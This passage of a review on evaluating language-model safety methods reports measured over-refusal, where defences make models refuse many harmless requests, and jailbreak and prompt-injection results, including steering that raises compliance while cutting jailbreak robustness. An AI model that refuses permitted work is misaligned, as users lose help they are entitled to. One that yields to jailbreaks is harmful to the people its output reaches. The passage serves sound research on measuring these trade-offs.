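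Another approach is to ask researchers directly. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% admitted to forming a hypothesis after seeing the results. Bell and Kampman suggested a similar survey of machine learning researchers, which would give a more direct estimate than any of these patterns.

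### Missing documentation and the Evaluation Cards audit

Missing documentation is much easier to count than selective reporting. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited a public collection of about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric included the settings needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, these were only the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the maximum output length. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also needed an evaluation plan and the limits on the test.

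| What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one of these settings | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Average share of basic settings present, where developers and outsiders both reported | 0.0% for developers, 16.6% for outsiders |
| Model and benchmark pairs with results from one party only | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Pairs with results from several parties where scores differed by more than 5% | 7.2% |
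| Groups of scores on the same metric from several organisations that differed by more than 5% | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

The 7.2% disagreement figure is a share of all pairs with reports from several parties, while the 51.9% figure covers only cases where several organisations published a score on the same metric. The second figure is more relevant to a reader who wants to compare two scores, but it is based on only 181 groups, which are not a random sample of published results.

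Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its scores on two independent sets of 200 questions will differ by more than five percentage points about a fifth of the time.

Errors in matching names could also create false disagreements. The team checked a sample of its automatic matches and found that 77.4% of benchmark matches were correct, compared with 98.3% of model matches. In one example from the audit, one organisation reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and another reports 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

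Test software can also cause large gaps. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the repository that supplied the audit's results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model that scored 63.7 on the MMLU exam with one testing program and 48.8 with another. A gap that favours the developer is more suspicious, but it could have the same cause. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a case in which Google's paper on its Gemini models reported an MMLU score of 71.8% and outside researchers reported 65.22%.

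The audit is strong evidence that readers cannot repeat or compare most published results, but it doesn't show that anyone hid bad results. Leaving out a temperature setting doesn't make a score look better, and some of the missing settings may appear in the original sources, since the repository accepts incomplete records and leaves unknown settings blank.

Well-documented results can still be selectively reported. A team could run an experiment twenty times and publish the code, the seed and every setting for only the best run. Another laboratory could reproduce that result exactly and never learn about the other nineteen runs.

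The audit found that only 0.8% of safety benchmark results came solely from the developer, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. However, these figures are for whole models. In papers that propose a new filter or steering method, the inventors usually run the tests themselves, and the audit provides little evidence of whether they left out a bad over-refusal score.

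Papers also contain plain mistakes. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a check of 100 highly cited papers by Fazekas and Kovács, part of their work on medical image processing. About 30% of the papers contained performance figures that could not all be true. Such contradictions suggest error or poor reporting rather than concealment, since authors who wanted to hide a bad result could have omitted it.

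### Innocent explanations

The computing required is a reasonable explanation for testing on few datasets, and Roque and colleagues mention it. It can explain why a paper uses four datasets instead of thirteen, but not why those four favour the new method. It also can't explain why developers withheld Chatbot Arena scores, since the tests had already taken place. For safety papers, it is a weak excuse for having no over-refusal test, since the safe part of XSTest, for example, has only 250 short requests.

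Page limits can explain why a paper puts a result in an appendix, as *ReasoningGuard* does with its over-refusal results. They don't explain why an abstract reports the comparison with the weaker baseline instead of the stronger one, since either would take up about as much space.

Authors may also leave out a test because it is no longer informative. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a mathematics test. Several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so the most likely reason is that the test had become too easy, although cost and marketing are also possible. This reason is less likely to explain missing over-refusal results, since recent methods still differ widely on over-refusal.

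Different research aims are a better explanation in some cases. Researchers studying physics-informed neural networks may have been interested in the technique for reasons other than speed. McGreivy and Hakim respond that both groups of papers compared their methods' accuracy with that of standard solvers, so comparing speed would have been just as relevant. A different aim also doesn't excuse a paper that recommends a safety filter without testing it for over-refusal.

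Lack of expertise probably accounts for many weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim note that even specialists find it hard to predict which numerical method will be fastest on a given equation. Honest mistakes could still bias the literature, because a mistake that makes a new method look good is more likely to lead to publication than one that makes it look bad. McGreivy and Hakim believe that most researchers mean well and that the incentives are at fault, since conferences and employers reward positive results.

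If a paper omits an outcome and its code is public, outsiders can sometimes measure it themselves. A bad result would show that the omission mattered to readers, but not whether the authors had known about that result.

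## Experiments that score one safety method on several outcomes

When researchers score the same intervention on several outcomes, they often find that it improves one and worsens another. The best evidence comes from running a model with and without the intervention, on the same requests and with the same judge, so that any difference in the scores comes from the intervention or from chance. These comparisons can reveal a trade-off under fixed conditions, but not how large it would be in a deployed system, where several safeguards may run together and most requests are harmless. Most of the models tested are open ones with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and larger or newer models may behave differently.

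### Steering that passes the ordinary checks

Goyal and Daumé steered four open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, to refuse fewer harmless requests. They compared five ways of finding the steering direction:

- Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations of one group of examples from those of another.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell the two groups apart, and its weights serve as the direction.
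- A supervised steering vector is a direction adjusted until the model becomes more likely to give the desired answers.
- Rank-1 representation finetuning combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector.
- Partial orthogonalization uses one direction for wrongful refusals and another for justified ones. It takes their overlap out of the first direction and then removes what is left from the model's activations.

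Goyal and Daumé tried to keep the steered models safe by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. For methods with adjustable strength, they picked the value that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. They then tested each model on 2,500 attacks, made by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, and averaged the results over three runs.

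The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The safety score is one minus the harm score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Steering method | Harmless requests answered (OR-Bench) | MMLU score | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
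| Supervised steering vector | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Rank-1 finetuning | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Partial orthogonalization | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

With partial orthogonalization, the model answered every harmless request, its exam score barely moved, and it stayed almost as safe on plain harmful requests. But its safety score under jailbreaks fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

The other models followed the same pattern. Across all 20 combinations of method and model, safety on plain harmful requests fell by an average of about 1 point out of 100. With jailbreaks, it fell in every combination, by 5 to 30 points and by about 16 on average. Goyal and Daumé describe the losses on Llama-3.1-8B as 35% to 55%. These percentages are relative to a starting score of 55, so the absolute drop was 19 to 30 points.

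The plain safety score may have held up partly because the team tuned the steering strength on similar requests. The tuning did not include jailbreaks. Adding them could help, though Goyal and Daumé warn that it may not help against new attacks. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 9 to 32 points when the training examples contained no refusals, and adding refusals made little difference.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so pushing a model towards answering harmless requests also makes it answer disguised harmful ones. Their plots, which reduce thousands of dimensions to two, make this explanation plausible but don't prove it.

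They also report that the largest gains in helpfulness often came with the largest losses in safety under attack, but this pattern is loose. On Llama-3.1-8B, partial orthogonalization gained far more on OR-Bench than the linear probe and lost slightly less safety under jailbreaks.

The second task, making a model follow a supplied document over what it learned in training, gave a similar result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that matched the document rose from 35% to between 52% and 57%, and accuracy without a document stayed close to its original 49%. But when the document was irrelevant, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball champions for a question about 1994, accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%. Accuracy with irrelevant documents fell in all 20 combinations of method and model.

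### Attack success and over-refusal in reasoning models

Most safety interventions are meant to make a model refuse more, so their likely side effect is over-refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured over-refusal for three defences that intervene in a reasoning model's chain of thought. SafePath-ZS begins the chain of thought with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." PSR (progressive self-reflection) pauses every 32 tokens to have the model classify its text as harmful or harmless, and discards the latest 32 tokens if the result is harmful. SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next token, on the assumption that the model is then settling on a decision.

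Ri and colleagues gave four open models 2,500 harmful requests designed to be hard to refuse and 2,885 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. Four classifiers labelled each reply, and the team averaged the labels. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate, and lower is better for both.

| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath-ZS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
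| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

In 10 of the 12 pairings of model and defence, attack success fell and over-refusal rose. No pairing improved both outcomes. PSR had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, and it made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests.

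SafePath-ZS cut attack success on all four models, but the number of wrongful refusals it added varied widely. For every 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests in the test, it prevented 187 harmful answers from Qwen3-8B and added 75 wrongful refusals. With Phi-4-Reasoning, it prevented 154 harmful answers and added 334 wrongful refusals. These ratios don't apply to ordinary use, where harmless requests rarely sound dangerous.

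Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly make models refuse more, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their results for Phi-4-Reasoning strongly support this. With each of the three defences, the model refused about 70% to 72% of harmless requests but only 67% to 68% of harmful ones.

The results for Olmo-3-7B-Think are less clear. Without a defence, it refused 29% of harmful requests and 21% of harmless ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. With SafePath-ZS, it refused 69% of harmful requests and 49% of harmless ones, a gap of 20 points. The wider gap could mean that the model became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but it could also result from the model becoming more cautious about everything.

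Another of the team's experiments may explain why the reminders work so bluntly. A simple classifier predicted whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. When the team generated eight answers from only the first fifth of each piece of reasoning, the answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse. If the decision is largely settled that early, a reminder may tilt it towards refusal without prompting the model to think the request through. The study covers models of moderate size and measures only refusal and compliance.

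### Defences that cost more than they appear to

*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) added a measure of general ability. It tested seven defences, five of them inference-time interventions, on seven models. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The team measured three outcomes:

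- **Utility** is accuracy on 570 multiple-choice questions adapted from MMLU. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.
- **Safety** is the attack success rate on about 3,000 prompts, which combine harmful requests with six kinds of attack.
- **Usability** is the false refusal rate on 500 requests that sound harmful. The source dataset labels half of the requests "harmless" and half "controversial", so some refusals in the second half may be reasonable.

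The table covers the five inference-time defences. Accuracy and false refusals are simple averages of the published figures for the seven models.

| Defence | What it does | Average fall in attack success | Accuracy | False refusals | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51% | 15% | 0.63 |
| Perplexity filter | blocks prompts that look like gibberish | 0% | 51% | 15% | 0.63 |
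| SmoothLLM | randomly changes characters in the prompt | 13% | 51% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Self-reminder | tells the model to behave responsibly | 16% | 51% | 40% | 0.61 |
| PAT | adds text tuned in advance to resist attacks | 7% | 44% | 30% | 0.59 |
| ICD | adds examples of refusals | 8% | 46% | 38% | 0.59 |

The self-reminder cut attack success the most and left average accuracy unchanged, but it caused the most false refusals. On Llama 3, accuracy fell from 66% to 64% while false refusals rose from 19% to 76%. On GPT-4, accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but false refusals also rose, from 9% to 22%.

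PAT and ICD reduced accuracy the most. On Llama 2, it fell from 31% to 2% with PAT and 3% with ICD. These drops may reflect formatting errors rather than lost knowledge, because the test also penalises answers in the wrong format. One version of Mistral scored only 18% without a defence, largely because it ignored the required format. Its score rose to 50% after a fine-tuning defence that happened to make it follow the format better. ICD also made Llama 2 refuse 91% of the harmless requests. Mai and colleagues read the replies and found that the model was refusing the harmful examples that ICD had added to the prompt, instead of responding to the user.

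The combined index is the geometric mean of accuracy, the share of attacks that fail and the share of harmless requests answered, so it treats the three as equally important. No defence scores higher on this index (0.63) than the self-reminder (0.61), even though the self-reminder stopped the most attacks. A developer worried mainly about attacks could reasonably disagree with this ranking, but would need the separate scores to make their own comparison.

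SafeUnlearn, a fine-tuning method, had the highest index, 0.65, and CST, another fine-tuning method, had the lowest, 0.31. Neither figure is comparable with the others, because Mai and colleagues tested SafeUnlearn on only two of the models and CST on only one. SmoothLLM, which scored highest among the inference-time defences, added an average delay of 0.83 seconds, but they did not measure delay precisely and the index does not include it.

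### Ability depends on the exam

The self-reminder may seem not to harm ability because the tests mostly measured knowledge. *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on reasoning models with MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). On R1-Qwen-32B, the self-reminder changed the MMLU score from 87% to 88% but cut the MATH500 score from 95.5% to 51.8%.

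The model may have stopped reasoning too early. On the smaller R1-Qwen-7B, the self-reminder cut the average length of the reasoning on MATH500 from about 3,000 tokens to 1,400, and the score fell from 92.9% to 74.5%. Mai and colleagues did not use reasoning models, and their models may not have lost accuracy in the same way. If those models did lose accuracy, an exam adapted from MMLU would probably not have shown it.

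Wang and colleagues compared their method with nine others. The table shows the six that need no training, tested on R1-Qwen-7B. The harm column averages results for final answers over two sets of harmful requests and four attacks. The column for harmless requests gives the share of safe XSTest requests that the model answered fully.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Average exam score | Harmless requests fully answered | Time per token |
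|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 71.6% | 96% | 1.00 |
| *ReasoningGuard* | 4.6% | 67.5% | 54% | 1.05 |
| ThinkingI | 10.1% | 66.5% | 42% | 1.03 |
| SafePath-ZS | 17.8% | 66.3% | 70% | 1.02 |
| Self-reminder | 19.7% | 64.5% | 82% | 1.00 |
| SmoothLLM | 29.9% | 43.2% | 74% | 1.37 |
| Paraphrase | 40.5% | 46.2% | 92% | 1.22 |

ThinkingI starts the model's reasoning with a statement that the model is helpful, respectful and honest. Paraphrase has another model reword the request. The six defences rank in nearly opposite orders on harm and on answering harmless requests. *ReasoningGuard* comes first on harm and on exam scores but fifth on answering harmless requests. Paraphrase does best on harmless requests and worst on harm.

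Wang and colleagues say that their method avoids exaggerated safety, another term for over-refusal. This is hard to accept for R1-Qwen-7B, because it fully refused 36% of the safe requests with the method and 2% without it. The claim is more plausible for three other models, whose full refusals rose to between 6% and 8%, but the share of safe requests they answered fully still fell by 10 to 18 percentage points.

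*ReasoningGuard*'s one-point lead over ThinkingI on exam scores in the table could easily be chance, since each exam had about 100 questions, judging from the published percentages. The fall in full answers to harmless requests, from 96% to 54%, is much too large to be chance, even if the test had only 50 requests. SmoothLLM's 28-point loss on the exams is also far larger than chance would explain, yet Mai and colleagues had found that SmoothLLM barely reduced accuracy. The two teams used different models and exams, and their papers don't show which of these differences mattered.

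### Safety, quality and delay

A trade-off between two outcomes may depend on how developers apply a method. Hu and colleagues showed this with contrastive decoding. It ruined answer quality in their pilot test when they applied it to every token, but in CARE they apply it only after the guard model flags a passage. They tested several versions on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Introspection is CARE's own self-criticism step, and Args decoding uses the guard model's scores to choose safer tokens.

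Quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the model's answer over its own. Delay is the average number of tokens a user waits for.

| Method | Harmful response rate | Quality | Delay (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | about 0 | – |
| Contrastive decoding after each flag | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Contrastive decoding from the first flag onwards | 3.54% | 45.41 | 39.91 |
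| Args decoding after each flag | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Introspection after each flag | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Applying contrastive decoding only to flagged passages improved both safety and quality compared with applying it everywhere. However, the guard model adds delay and requires extra computation.

Introspection does better than applying contrastive decoding after each flag on all three outcomes (harm, answer quality and speed), though the difference in harm is negligible. Args decoding has slightly higher answer quality than introspection. Turning on contrastive decoding at the first flag and then no longer checking is safer and faster than introspection, but gives worse answers. The best choice depends on how much a developer values each outcome.

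The ranking also changes with the strength of the intervention. At full strength, the version that stops checking after the first flag had a lower harmful response rate (3.54%) than the version that keeps checking (4.57%). At three-quarters strength, it had a higher rate (9.57% against 7.32%). The version that stops checking had a shorter delay and lower quality at both strengths.

Hu and colleagues then tested how much safer introspection became when users waited longer. Allowing more attempts to rewrite a flagged passage lowered the harmful response rate until it levelled off at about 4.5%. Holding back more tokens before showing them to the user lowered the rate to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. Quality declined gradually in both cases. The method's harmful response rate therefore depends on how long its developers are willing to make users wait.

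## How the choice of judge, dataset and settings changes the result

Even if every study reported harm, over-refusal and utility, the results would be hard to compare if teams measured them differently. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is already a serious problem in language-model safety research. They find sources of error in the datasets, the attack software and the judging. Most of their examples concern attacks, but researchers use the same tests to evaluate defences.

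### Two judges, the same replies

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models, using 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and compared how two common judges labelled the 5,269,564 replies. HarmBench's own judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that outputs yes or no. The judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark is a smaller fine-tuned Gemma model that outputs a harm score from 0 to 1, and the team counted any score above 0.5 as harmful.

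The StrongREJECT judge gave consistently lower attack success rates, as expected, because it defines success more strictly. The gap varied by attack and model, so the choice of judge could change how methods rank. Biases reached 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models, and the gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose the first judge gives defence A an attack success rate of 30% and defence B 40%. If the second judge's rates are 5 points lower for A and 25 points lower for B, B ranks as safer, at 15% against A's 25%.

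The comparison includes no human labels, so it can't show which judge is more accurate. Beyer and colleagues reason that when two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, but this is true only if both are meant to apply the same definition of harm. Here one judge's definition is stricter, which explains some of the disagreement.

### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels. Its researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both plain and with four kinds of attack. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as likely harmful, and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. The paper mistakenly swaps this percentage with the one for harmless replies.

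The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful according to the human labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B. Changing the cutoff would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's replies, depending on the attack.

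Judges may still do better than chance on a whole test. The researchers labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged, so the sample leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The labellers counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its information was wrong, so a strict human definition of harm doesn't explain the poor results.

False alarms matter most when an attacker gets many attempts, because they accumulate as real successes do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has about a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 25% would become 20%. In one of the paper's comparisons,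 the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this correction. The correction ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, which the researchers could not count because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge considered safe.

Adding more judges is only a partial remedy. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels.

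### A safety gain that depended on the judge

The choice of judge can also change how much an intervention appears to help. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a safety prompt for medical questions. The prompt told the model to list what evidence it had and what was missing, decide whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it did not.

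Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each answered 300 questions twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the safety prompt, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. Many of the questions left out relevant clinical details. The primary outcome was unsafe overconfidence, which broadly means giving a definite diagnosis or plan without enough information. In the paper's introduction, the full definition counts an answer as unsafe only if the model neither states its uncertainty nor asks for the missing information, but in the methods section either omission seems to be enough.

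Afrasyab chose GPT-5.4-nano as the judge in advance. In its ratings, unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% to 24.7% with the safety prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the same answers using the same instructions.

| Measure | GPT-5.4-nano | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in unsafe answers, main test | 24.7 points | 13.1 points |
| Fall in unsafe answers, cases with contradictory evidence | 19.3 points | 5.5 points |
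| Answers that only this judge called unsafe, out of 3,534 | 1,147 | 15 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 21.8 to 27.7 points, which excludes the second judge's estimate. Such an interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the choice of judge. In the cases with contradictory evidence, the safety prompt appeared to make Gemini 3.5 Flash worse when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and better when Sonnet was.

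The judges agreed on 67% of the answers, but they would have agreed on about 59% by chance, given how often each rated an answer unsafe. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.19.

Afrasyab asked three physicians to rate samples of the answers without knowing the model, the prompt or the judges' labels. In a sample of 120, the physicians called 6.7% of answers unsafe by majority vote, while GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%. A second sample included 46 usable answers that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Sonnet had called safe. Two physicians called all 46 safe. Afrasyab excluded the third physician's ratings of that sample, partly because 79 of the 90 explanations were nearly identical.

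A third sample was meant to include more unsafe answers. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that a majority of physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. Six cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the judge misses unsafe answers.

That false-alarm rate can't apply to answers written with the safety prompt, because GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 24.7% of those in total. This suggests that the judge raised false alarms less often when models used the safety prompt, though the comparison is rough because the samples contain different mixes of answers. If so, part of the measured safety gain came from fewer false alarms rather than safer answers.

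The prompt changed the models' behaviour, raising the share of answers that asked for missing information from 10.6% to 63.8%. Afrasyab also tested whether the prompt's section headings alone explained the judge's ratings. When a prompt used the same headings but told the models to commit to an answer, GPT-5.4-nano rated 79.8% of answers unsafe, compared with 22.9% for the safety prompt on the same questions. The evidence that the prompt reduces overconfidence is therefore much stronger than any estimate of the size of the reduction. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses on answerable cases, by amounts that varied widely between models. Afrasyab is the study's only author and founded the company that funded it.

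### Small changes to the test

Settings that papers often don't report can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same 100 requests and six versions of the test software. They varied the chat template (the formatting that separates the user's text from the model's), the filter that removes inputs no user could type, the numerical precision of the model's weights, and the system prompt.

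| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template, strict filter | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Meta's template, two other filters | 78% and 73% |
| Meta's template, weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Some of the spread from 71% to 85% could be due to chance. If five identical versions had each used a fresh set of 100 requests, the highest and lowest results would differ by about 10 points on average. Reusing the same requests should reduce that noise, so the settings probably explain part of the difference. The 47% result is too far from the others to be due to chance.

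In another test, on Llama 2, the software failed to account for an invisible whitespace token. This cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 63% without causing an obvious error. A team that made this mistake while testing a defence might attribute the drop of 28 percentage points to the defence.

How a model picks each token also affects the result. Most robustness tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, but chatbots usually pick with some randomness. A model that gives a harmful answer to a certain request one time in twenty could look safe on that request under greedy decoding.

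### How many requests are enough

A rate measured on a small dataset is imprecise even with a perfect judge. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of n requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successful attacks out of 150, where the standard error is about 4.1 percentage points and the interval runs from roughly 42% to 58%.

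Commonly used sets of harmful requests contain about 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers test on only 40 or 50. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for several set sizes.

| Requests | Example | Margin at a rate of 50% | Margin at a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | subsets in some papers | ±14 points | ±8 points |
| 150 | Beyer and colleagues' example | ±8 points | ±5 points |
| 250 | safe requests in XSTest | ±6 points | ±4 points |
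| 400 | HarmBench | ±5 points | ±3 points |
| 1,306 | harmless requests in CoCoNot | ±3 points | ±2 points |

A result of zero is also uncertain. If a defended model gives no harmful answers to 50 requests, the 95% interval for its true rate of harmful answers still extends to about 7%. A team would need about 430 requests for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 10% to 5%. It would need somewhat fewer if both methods answered the same requests.

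Beyer and colleagues show how sample size and judging can together change the result of a comparison, using scores they estimated from a chart in a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, an automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe (p ≈ 0.004). With human checking, the figures were 92% and 90% (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5.

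o1 answered 92.8% of XSTest's 250 safe requests and Claude answered 88.8%, but this difference was not significant either (p ≈ 0.12). Beyer and colleagues still consider the original paper's overall findings sound because it also used larger internal datasets. Their significance tests treat the two models' results as independent, but both models received the same requests, so a paired test could give different p-values.

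### Relative and absolute utility

Researchers can measure utility by comparing a model with another model or by checking its answers against known correct ones. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that the two approaches can disagree. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page.

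The usual relative measure of utility is the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's. Absolute utility is the average score against correct answers, such as accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Some earlier papers calculated win rates for a model with and without a defence, both against the same older reference model, and concluded that the defence preserved utility because the two win rates were similar. Jia and colleagues object that two win rates can be similar because both models are poor, or both can be high because the reference model is weak.

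They re-evaluated two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both retrain the model, so they are not inference-time interventions, but the problem with the measure is the same. This time the reference was the undefended model, so a defence that did no damage should have a win rate near 50% if the judge has to choose one answer.

| Model | Win rate against the undefended model | Average score, seven language tasks | Accuracy, MMLU questions |
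|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The defences reduced utility on both measures, but the two measures rank them differently. SecAlign has the better win rate, while StruQ scores better on the seven tasks, which include summarising text and detecting spam. Someone who mostly wants fluent answers to open questions might therefore choose a different defence from someone who needs a spam filter. A win rate also means little unless the paper names the reference model. In Hu and colleagues' tests of CARE, for instance, GPT-4o was both the reference model and the judge.

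Jia and colleagues found a similar problem with summary scores for filters. PromptGuard, a filter that runs alongside a model, had a high AUC of 0.92 on one benchmark but flagged 89% of the clean inputs. AUC summarizes performance across all possible cutoffs, whereas a filter in use has only one, and PromptGuard's was far too low for that benchmark. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had an AUC of 1.00 on a second benchmark and still missed 69% of attacks.

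### Recommendations and objections

Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, using a small, fixed subset for development and the full set for main claims. They want researchers to document settings such as templates and numerical precision, compare attacks at equal effort or equal success, and report over-refusal alongside safety. They also recommend using several judges, checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence, and sampling several replies per request. Under their proposal, reviewers and conferences would enforce these rules.

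The paper presents opposing views, including that small datasets make research faster and cheaper, especially for universities, since some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model queries per request. A small sample can also be enough when an effect is large. The argument about speed and cost is good for early experiments but weaker for over-refusal tests, which need only one reply per request. Small datasets can also create work for other researchers, who have to rerun older methods on their own subset before comparing results.

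The paper also cites evidence that 100 well-chosen questions can approximate a model's score on all of MMLU, which has more than 15,000. But MMLU questions have fixed correct answers, while responses to harmful requests have to be scored by a judge. Choosing the requests carefully would not correct a judge that scores one defence more leniently than another.

Harm may be too ambiguous for any perfectly objective measure, and the best researchers can do may be to keep improving their judges. Teams could still use the same judge and have people check its verdicts. Checking 100 replies would reveal a judge that is wrong a third of the time, but could easily miss a difference of a few points between two defences.

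The broadest objection is that machine learning has progressed despite flawed measures. Image generators, for example, improved quickly while researchers criticised the standard metrics for disagreeing with human perception. Noisy tests may well be enough for a field to find large improvements over several years. A developer choosing between two filters today has a harder problem, because the difference between them may be smaller than the error from the judge or the sample.

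### How medicine chooses instruments

Once medical researchers have agreed on outcomes, they can choose instruments with the guideline by Prinsen and colleagues, which came from COMET and COSMIN, an initiative that sets standards for choosing health measurement instruments. It has four steps:

1. Define the outcome and the group of patients in detail.
2. Find the existing instruments, preferably through a systematic review.
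3. Assess the quality of each instrument and how practical it is to use.
4. Agree on one instrument for each outcome, with patients among those who decide.

In the third step, researchers first check content validity, which is whether the instrument covers what it is supposed to measure. If it doesn't, they drop it without further testing. If it does, they check whether its items fit together, and then test other properties such as reliability. For reliability, the guideline sets a minimum of 0.70 on a weighted kappa or a similar statistic. The two judges in Afrasyab's study had a kappa of 0.19, although two of the physicians reached 0.92 on the third sample.

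Making a test easier to judge can also reduce its content validity. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges assess most accurately, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. If subtle harms are the hardest to judge, this benchmark may leave them out.

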